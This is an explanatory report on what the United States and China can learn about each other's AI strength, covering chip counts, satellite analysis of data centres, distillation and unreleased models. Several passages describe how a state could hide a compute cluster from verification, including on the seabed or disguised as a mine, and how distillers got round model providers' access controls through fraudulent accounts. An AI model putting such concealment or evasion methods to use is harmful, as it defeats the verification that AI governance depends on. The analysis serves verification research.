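# What rival states cannot know about each other's AI, and how that affects deterrence and war

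## What does it mean not to know how strong a rival's AI is?

Governments now count artificial intelligence (AI) among the sources of national power, and they try to estimate how much of it their rivals have. They do this badly, partly because of the technology itself. The United States and China lead the field, and neither their governments nor the companies that build the systems have much incentive to disclose their progress or constraints. *Beyond the Benchmarks*, a report from JPMorganChase's research centre, concludes that, as a result, the true position usually stays hidden until some event exposes it.

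The bank's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a model called R1 in January 2025. R1 came much closer to American performance than most people had thought possible, and investors took almost $600 billion off the value of Nvidia, the American chip designer, in a day. Many commentators then made the opposite mistake and announced that China had caught up. Almost two years later, China's best models were still about six months behind the best American ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

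### Four questions about a rival

"How strong is their AI?" bundles together several questions, and people often take evidence on one of them as evidence on another.

A government wants to know the capability of a rival's AI systems, meaning what they can do when someone uses them well, whether or not anyone has yet seen them do it. It also wants to know what military use the rival can make of them. That depends on the armed forces as much as on the software, so a state with the better model could still have the weaker force. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American AI company OpenAI, reports interviews with national security leaders who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone sitting before a feast with his jaw wired shut.

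How fast the rival is improving is a separate question, because rankings go out of date within weeks. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. It fell because newer American models had passed it.

A state also has to judge what its rival intends, and test scores are almost no help with that. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both for repairing them and for exploiting them. Governments publish plans, but observers misread those too. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian complains that Americans who fear Chinese AI keep mistaking Beijing's stated ambitions for capabilities it already has.

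### Why nobody can count a trained model

Analysts can estimate much of a rival's strength in older weapons by counting them. A tank or a missile is a physical object in one place, so satellites can photograph it. Weapons of the same type also perform similarly, so multiplying the count by known performance gives a fair first estimate of force.

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a computer can easily copy. An analyst therefore learns little from the number of copies, and a photograph of the building that houses the servers does not show what the model can do. People can also carry the file across borders. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, planning to train a model on rented servers there and bring it home. Even someone who has the file cannot tell what the model can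 do by reading the numbers. They have to run the model and test it, and the result depends on how they do so. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower when the testers left out a prompt supplied by Z.ai. The result also depends on computing time, since, as Pruet and colleagues point out, a model can do many tasks on a longer run that it fails on a short one.

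### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

A known unknown is a question that a state knows it cannot answer, such as how many AI chips a rival holds. An unknown unknown is a possibility that a state has not thought of, so the state has not estimated its probability or told spies to look for it. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a press briefing in February 2002, when a reporter asked him about evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. American aerospace and defence engineers had already been using "unk-unks" for decades to mean unforeseen problems in a new design.

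Economists use a different division, which goes back to Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where someone can work out the odds, as an insurer does, and "uncertainty" for the rest. The political scientist Peter Katzenstein applies the distinction to world politics in *"An Imaginary Knowledge of the Perfect Truth" Meets the Risk-Uncertainty Conundrum* (2025). For him, uncertainty covers both events that we can name but whose probability we cannot calculate, such as acts of terrorism, and cases where we know neither the event nor the probability, such as the effects of technologies not yet invented. Formal theorists call this last condition unawareness. It deserves its own name because a government can at least plan for a danger it can describe.

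CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 is a fair example of risk. On a test of translating software tools from one programming language to another, the model passed 41.7 per cent of the hidden checks, give or take 4.5 points, against 78.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An official can use that result to estimate how GLM-5.2 would do on similar tasks, with a known margin of error. The estimate doesn't extend to other kinds of task, and testers can produce one only for a model they can access.

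The future of submarine detection is an example of uncertainty. Several nuclear powers hide part of their arsenal at sea, on submarines that deter attack because they are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, the science would then be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the end of that boat's service life. Nobody can give this scenario a credible probability. Pruet and colleagues judge the technical uncertainties too large for any quantitative estimate, at present, of how far AI will disrupt the timetable of military science. An official who assigns such an event a 20 per cent chance has not turned the uncertainty into risk, though Katzenstein thinks that students of politics try to do so all the time. One of his cautionary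 cases is Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, who bet around 1980 that the Soviet Union would last another century.

Unawareness is harder to illustrate because naming a possibility makes us aware of it, so the examples have to come from the past. Pruet and colleagues mention quantum algorithms for breaking encryption, the gene-editing method CRISPR, and capable generative AI, all of which came as a surprise. A planner listing the threats from computers in 2010 would probably not have included a program trained to predict text that could also write working attacks on other software. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists superweapons that advanced AI might produce, including sensors that make the ocean transparent, and ends with an entry for weapons no one can yet foresee.

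People can be surprised by a possibility they have already considered. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine"; Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford had considered the possibility and given it a probability near zero, so he was wrong about a known unknown, and a better argument could have corrected him.

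### What the rival knows, and what nobody knows

Some of what a state cannot find out about a rival's AI is private information, which one side knows about its own strength and the other does not. Such technical secrets can last for years. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, a way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it secret for years before anyone described it in the open literature. Britain's private information was an unknown unknown to any government that had never imagined such a method.

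Other gaps are shared ignorance, meaning that even the side that owns the system doesn't know the answer. This is common in AI. By Pruet and colleagues' rough estimate, early in 2026 the United States had more than five million processors dedicated to AI, enough to produce several times as much text each day as all the books ever written. Yet that output had not changed the foundations of national power. They write that either the models were not capable enough or people had not yet found the right methods for using them. If people at a leading developer cannot tell which, a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to do better by stealing the developer's files.

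A state can disclose private information, and a spy can steal it, but if neither side knows something, only more research and testing can reveal it, and one side may learn it before the other. The bargaining theory of war doesn't fit this shared ignorance well, because it mostly concerns facts that one side has and could in principle reveal.

Second-order uncertainty means not knowing what the rival believes about you. Beijing, for example, may want to know whether Washington feels safely ahead. Published tests suggest that it should. But Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Many of them also suspected that China had some hidden advantage that the tests do not capture. Public statements would not settle the question either. David Sacks, as White House adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months. Jensen Huang, the head of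 Nvidia, who wants to sell chips to China, has said that the country is "nanoseconds behind". Beijing has to guess which of these views would guide American policy in a crisis, and Washington has to make the same kind of guess about Beijing.

### Deterrence, prevention and pre-emption

Beliefs about the strength of a rival's AI matter because deterrence depends on them. To deter a rival is to persuade it not to act, either by threatening a punishment that outweighs the gain or by convincing it that the action would fail. Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an AI counterpart, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project aimed at dominance.

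In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to make itself safer leave others less safe, so they arm in turn, even though nobody wanted a conflict. AI probably makes this worse, because a data centre built for commerce can also serve an army.

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes is imminent, and the textbook case is Israel's strike on the Egyptian air force in June 1967. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples of preventive thinking from the early nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to halt the rise of the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Writers on AI often blur the two terms. Pruet and colleagues, for instance, use "preemptive" for an attack by a lagging state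 that fears what the leader's AI will become, though such an attack is strictly preventive.

Such a state most fears that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "strategic monopoly" for nearly the same thing. They distinguish it from a lesser superiority that would let a state subdue its adversaries in many ways while their nuclear deterrents still worked.

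### The United States and China in late 2026

Private companies build nearly all of these systems. The best-known American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so foreigners can download and test them.

The United States' lead over China in AI is well established, but the size of that lead is less certain. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found that American developers built every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

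Most estimates from 2026 are similar. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, about equal overall to an American model from the previous December, a lag of six months. In hacking and other cyber skills, the lag was four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best downloadable models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. In July, however, the two institutes' joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) placed Kimi K3 "significantly below" the newest frontier models.

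By autumn, published comparisons gave conflicting impressions of how far Chinese models trailed American ones. After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the gap on a test called LiveBench was 3 per cent (81.1 points against 83.4), down from 9 per cent in May. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported this as the smallest gap yet. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Bloomberg's figure describes scores already achieved, while Ahmed's describes a lag that may yet open up, and a percentage of a score does not convert into months. All these figures also cover only models that outsiders could examine, so they leave out any model that a laboratory has kept to itself.

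The gap in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, is much wider. 80,000 Hours puts the American total at roughly 16 times China's, and Epoch AI estimated in November that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on compute alone. The actual lag is about half a year shorter, and much of the difference comes from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the lag at three to six months and quotes an estimate by Saif Khan, a Washington analyst, that the lag could almost double without distillation.

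China's position depends in part on what American companies do next. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish the capability China has developed itself from the capability it gets from the United States through routes such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They prefer to ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Test scores don't measure that gap, because they combine the two kinds of capability.

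## What can one state see of another's AI programme?

A state can learn about a rival's AI without the rival's cooperation by counting chips, photographing buildings, reading what the rival's companies publish, testing their models, intercepting messages and recruiting informants. Private researchers now do much of this work in public, so others can check how much each method reveals. Most of their evidence concerns compute, the part of an AI programme that takes up space and draws power, though compute doesn't determine how capable a model will be.

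### Counting chips

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Very few companies can make such chips, so outsiders can follow the supply. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. The import database in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines production figures with customs records to estimate where the chips end up.

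The scarcest component also limits what a state could gain by cheating. For Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, that component is memory. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Totals for a whole country are much less certain. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up shipments, domestic production, reported smuggling and rented capacity, and arrived at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Another ChinaTalk analyst, working separately, estimated the computing that China's AI services require and got 2.8 million. The agreement is limited support for either figure, because the second depends heavily on an assumption about how many chips are in use. It starts from 558,000 H100-equivalents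 and divides that by 20 per cent, the assumed share of the country's chips working at any moment. The analyst thought anything from 10 to 30 per cent was plausible, which would give totals of 5.6 million and 1.9 million respectively. In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Six months of growth may explain part of the difference.

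Smuggled chips leave no accurate customs record, and rented ones sit in a third country. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, its estimate of the rented share fell from more than a third in April to about a fifth in November, when it had a new model of Chinese compute. A US rule that took effect on 19 November may give Washington a better view. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute, and the US government treats a data centre that won't identify its customers as a possible violator. Washington doesn't need Beijing's consent for this because the data centres are outside China.

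### Photographing a data centre

The comparison of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is a good test of what open sources can establish. Satellites cannot photograph the chips inside a building, but AI servers produce so much heat that their owners have to install large cooling units outside, usually on the roof. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) identified and counted those units in commercial satellite images. Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but the northern zone has far fewer cooling towers, so they concluded that it probably holds no powerful AI chips. The four finished buildings in the other zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment.

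Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were operating. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which meant they were turning. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running.

Cottier and Bye assumed, with no photograph to confirm it, that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier, which gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 910Bs. By Huawei's own disclosures, a 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100. The total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in a public directory, also allows for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for the district. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives the power estimate some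 independent support, reporting that the site's electrical substation has a capacity of 304 MW and its backup generators 230 MW.

The calculation that Horinger has 7 per cent as much capacity as Colossus 2 depends on this estimate. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the interval gives a range of 3 to 12 per cent, and even at the top of that range the American site would be many times bigger. The comparison is less informative about China as a whole, because Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they may have missed some.

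Epoch AI's directory entry is dated 6 November, but the latest of these pictures was from 20 August, 11 weeks earlier. The published log has no observation between June 2025 and March 2026 for the first building to open. A government with its own satellites can look more often. Epoch AI filled one gap with a local government notice that builders had filed completion papers for the fourth building in September. It expects that building to be running by late December.

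A state could mislead analysts of satellite images by putting cooling towers on an empty hall and leaving the fans on. Even without deception, a finished building may be partly idle. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes high vacancy rates in Chinese data centres. *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* (Jacobs) reports that fan speed alone can change an estimate of power by a factor of two. Epoch AI is 80 per cent confident that a site's true power lies between 66 and 150 per cent of its estimate, according to PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*.

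Electricity records would be more current than photographs and could help identify a data centre, which draws a high and nearly constant load. But so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. An outsider also needs the local utility's cooperation to see the records, and a data centre that generates its own power on site won't appear in them.

### How large a data centre could stay hidden?

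Koopmanschap and Barten estimate a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster from the number of AI chips that cannot be traced. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and the remaining 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace much of the 4.5 million chips not traced to specific companies. That would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which is roughly the most a hidden cluster could hold.

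The reduction from 4.5 million to one million is a judgement, and nobody has traced the chips. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's map of large data centres covered only about 15 per cent of the world's AI chips, so a company could keep chips that analysts have attributed to it in a building they have never seen. Even the lower figure is close to the size of Colossus 2, the biggest known site, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Counting chips therefore rules out a secret site several times larger, but not one of the same size.

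A site that large is hard to hide because of its physical presence. Koopmanschap and Barten rate four ways of finding a data centre, first assuming its owner does not try to conceal it. The sizes are in H100-equivalents.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | works | works | fails | fails | no cooperation |
| Aircraft | works | works | works partly | fails | access to the airspace |
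| Electricity records | works | works partly | works partly | fails | help from the utility |
| Documents, informants and staff records | works | works | works partly | works partly | varies |

If the owner tries to hide a site, satellites, aircraft and electricity records are only partly effective at detecting one with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they fail to detect smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. A rival state can also close its airspace and withhold its electricity records, which leaves satellites and informants.

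Smaller data centres are harder to detect because their cooling equipment looks ordinary. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it has an array of cooling towers, which few buildings that small have. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. The detection threshold of 10,000 H100s comes from one open study, in which a program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

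A hidden site in this range would be small by current standards. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents set the world record in September 2024, but the record has since doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. A cluster of that size would now have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's compute. A state that hides its main project must therefore run it with much less compute in one place than its rivals use openly.

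A state might try to hide a data centre on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules. The site would need 150 to 200 MW, which submarine cables can easily carry, and the water would cool the chips. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, and technicians cannot reach into a sealed capsule to reseat a cable. The operator would have to install a lot of spare equipment and accept long delays.

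Once the capsules were in place, they would be hard to find. Teague and colleagues calculate that in most open coastal water the waste heat would change the surface temperature by less than its natural variation. A microphone would have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to pick them up, probably inside the rival's territorial waters, and the hum of the transformers would resemble that of a wind farm or a pumping station. Construction is much easier to see, because satellites can follow the ships that lay submarine cables. There are only about 60 of these ships in the world, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables.

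Teague and colleagues judge that builders could evade detection more easily with either of two kinds of data centre on land than with one underwater. The first is an underground data centre disguised as a mine, which could have its own power supply and be repaired normally. The second, an ordinary-looking industrial building, would be easier still, because equipment can arrive in normal shipments and staff can come and go unnoticed. Once built, both might be easier to find than capsules on the seabed, but their construction attracts less attention. This ranking is plausible, though Teague and colleagues made detailed calculations only for the underwater case.

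### Publications, published models and people

Scientific papers and job advertisements can show which problems a laboratory is working on and what skills it lacks. But they often appear months after the decisions behind them, and a laboratory can stop publishing or advertise posts it doesn't mean to fill. A sudden stop in publishing can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

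Tests of a published model are better evidence, but they set only a lower bound on what its developer can do, because the developer may since have built a better model and kept it private. Models can also carry traces of the hardware that produced them. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories carry traces of Blackwell chips, Nvidia hardware that Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle. If that is right, the published model files are evidence of a chip supply that doesn't appear in customs records. Developers may be able to remove these traces once they learn what they are.

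Intercepted communications can be only hours old, but they reveal little about training itself. The heavy data traffic of a training run passes between machines inside the building, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that the owner can disconnect the training network from the outside world. Messages between managers or officials are more useful because they may disclose plans and private doubts, but people who suspect they are being monitored can also use them to mislead.

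Informants may be the only source on an unreleased model or the purpose of an anonymous building, but their information may be wrong or years out of date. In 2026, for example, a transcript leaked of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussing Huawei's hardware and his company's computing resources with investors. Founders have reasons to sound confident in front of investors, so Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compared his technical claims with published papers and supply-chain data. An intelligence service has to check an informant's report in the same way, often with less to compare it against.

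### An open country with secret models, and the reverse

Beijing can learn a great deal about American data centres from public documents. Jacobs describes how Epoch AI mapped them using building permits, gas turbine permits and aerial photographs. Epoch estimated that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio draws about 691 MW and has cost 18 billion dollars to build. At Colossus 2, its researchers found the turbines across the state border in Mississippi, and the owner, Elon Musk, had already announced how many processors were running. But American companies hide some projects behind shell companies, and PurePC quotes the researchers as admitting that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it. The leading American developers also keep the weights of their best models secret, so Chinese officials can usually test those models only as a customer would, if the developer offers them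 at all.

American analysts, by contrast, can download most of the best Chinese models, but they know less about the companies and buildings behind them. Published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues, who mapped more than a thousand sites to produce their own. By their estimate, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the country's capacity. Because ByteDance is a private company, it doesn't publish the accounts that a listed American firm must file.

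*Can China's chips power its AI boom?*, in the state-run Global Times, calls the country's AI build-out "far from opaque" and cites a tender in which China Telecom sought 5,248 AI servers. Such public records are useful, and a local filing helped Epoch AI date a building at Horinger. But a tender covers only what a company is willing to buy openly, so it is poor evidence against the smuggling allegations that the newspaper dismisses as absurd.

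Washington therefore gets its clearest view of Chinese capability from model weights that Chinese companies choose to publish. If they stopped, American testers would have to rely on whatever paid access the companies still offered. Beijing learns about American construction through planning rules, company disclosures and a free press, which Washington would find slower and harder to cut off.

### What US intelligence has published

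The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) released its unclassified Annual Threat Assessment in March 2026. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major subtheme of the assessment. The agencies call China the "most capable competitor" to the United States in AI and judge that it aims to become the world leader by 2030. They write that China is using its large pool of talent, extensive data, government funding and growing foreign partnerships to drive adoption at scale. They also expect Beijing to speed up its efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI.

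The passages on AI and on China's overall strategy contain no estimate of how many chips China has, how good its models are or how far it trails, and no description of how its armed forces use AI. Dawn had already reported the 2030 goal from the previous year's assessment. The agencies do give numbers on other subjects. They count 42 icebreakers in Russia's Arctic fleet and project that the missiles threatening the American homeland will increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

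U.S. intelligence agencies may have classified figures for Chinese AI. They offer policymakers more information in a classified setting, and ChinaTalk published its own count hoping that the government already had a credible one in secret. But in a passage on weapons of mass destruction, the agencies acknowledge that dual-use technologies make it harder to detect what other states are developing.

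## Why do the visible signs say so little about strength?

States can most easily gather evidence about hardware, which is several steps removed from military strength. Developers have to use computing power to train a model, someone has to find out what the model can do, and an army has to learn to use it. Each step adds uncertainty to an estimate that starts from a count of chips.

### From chips to a trained model

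Two laboratories with the same chips can produce very different models if one has better training methods. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Epoch AI explains that better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. A laboratory that doubles its efficiency gains as much as it would from doubling its computing power, without any visible change to its buildings.

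In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast AI algorithms become more efficient. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability and fitted the equation capability = k × ln(compute) + b, where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They compared large and small models that Meta had built with the same methods and found an average k of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

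Suppose a government knows a rival's training compute to within a factor of two either way, a fourfold range, and knows that the rival's algorithms lie somewhere between today's best and the best of a year ago, a sixfold range. The rival's effective compute could then be anywhere in a 24-fold range. In the equation, a 24-fold difference is worth 0.168 × ln 24, or about 0.53 units of capability, and the frontier advances by about 0.55 units a year. Even with intelligence this good, the government could place the rival's model only to within about a year of progress, while the American lead over China that such estimates are meant to measure averages seven months.

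The sixfold rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three families of Meta's Llama models, and their estimates run from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Llama 3.1 alone implies about twentyfold a year, which would widen the 24-fold range to 80-fold. The uncertainty in capability would still be close to a year, because the same data imply that extra compute helps less.

A government seldom knows how much compute went into a particular model. Chip counts give a national total, which companies divide between many uses. Qian cites an estimate that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, fell from 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent by late 2026. Over the same period, the share for later training rose from about 5 to 55 per cent. A busy data centre looks the same in satellite images during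 either kind of training.

Outsiders have misjudged training compute even for companies whose models they use every day. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic had corrected a similar mistake early in 2025, when it told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). Anyone who can see a model's abilities but overestimates its compute must also be underestimating its developer's algorithms. Anthropic can't easily compare itself with its competitors either.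 IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its peers but has no access to their data.

At 40 per cent of its peak speed, an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so some 32,000 of them could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in three months. Outside analysts cannot rule out a hidden data centre of that size. A secret site could therefore train a leading model, though it probably could not do all the research behind it. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments and practice tasks use so much of it.

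Chinese companies report gains in efficiency too. According to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI credits two changes in its model's architecture with making Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor. If that is right, the changes helped the company about as much as 2.5 times the compute would have, without requiring more chips.

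### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, adds capability that cannot be detected by counting chips. The owner of the stronger model has already done the trial and error behind good answers, so the imitator needs much less compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency calculation because the compute used in a distilled model's own training is a poor guide to what it can do.

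On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the six companies named: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these firms have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with Beijing's knowledge. The firms hide their location behind resellers and spread the requests over pools of accounts. CyberScoop quotes the agencies calling distillation the core of the firms' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* (2026) reports that the agencies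 believe distillation reduces the need for compute, electricity and basic research.

The Korea Times reports that Beijing rejects the charges and says many AI companies use distillation. Much of the detailed evidence comes from American companies, which gain if Washington restricts their Chinese competitors. But the evidence is specific. According to Just Security, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

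The size of the benefit is harder to establish. The Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation recovers about six and a half months for China is based on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments with R1. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that the full benefit of following close behind is probably larger. For example, a Chinese laboratory can wait a few months and buy the datasets and practice tasks that an American one paid a premium for.

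The benefit of distillation is also likely to change. ChinaTalk cites early evidence from Anthropic that its new safeguards, which include hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Customers can still see the code a model writes and many of the actions it takes, and a distiller can check copied code by running it. The agencies also suggest that American companies send suspected distillers altered answers, or answers from a weaker model, without telling them. A Chinese developer could then unknowingly train on bad data, and neither side would know how much harm the data had done.

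### From a trained model to a demonstrated ability

A developer's strongest model is often one that outsiders have never used. Kaplan's post included scores for three unreleased Anthropic models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the best of them scored 186.3 on the company's capability index in November. Fable 5.2, the best released model, scored 179.4. Released Claude models had gained 9.5 points since June, and at that rate anyone who judged Anthropic by its products was three or four months out of date.

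Leaving out internal models can also distort estimates of how fast AI is progressing. METR, an independent American evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Even METR's readers saw only part of the evidence, because the published report omits some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

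Less is known about unreleased Chinese models. ChinaTalk adds two months to the usual estimate of the American lead because American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. But Carlos Perez, a security specialist interviewed by The Cipher Brief, says China runs models that it doesn't make public, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than the published one.

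Testing a model takes skill as well as access. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 show how much that maximum can change. Developers judge pretraining by its "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. Kaplan attributes such differences to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever works. A spy who stole GPT-4o's files and tested them thoroughly would not have learned how good o1 was going to be.

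Even OpenAI's own staff could not have told a spy everything its models would be able to do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear as the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell. GPT-4 turned out to be good at solving problems in written steps, so OpenAI developed that skill deliberately, which led to its reasoning models. More recently, strong abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged in the same unplanned way. A state that steals a model's weights must still work out what the model can do, probably with fewer people who know the system well.

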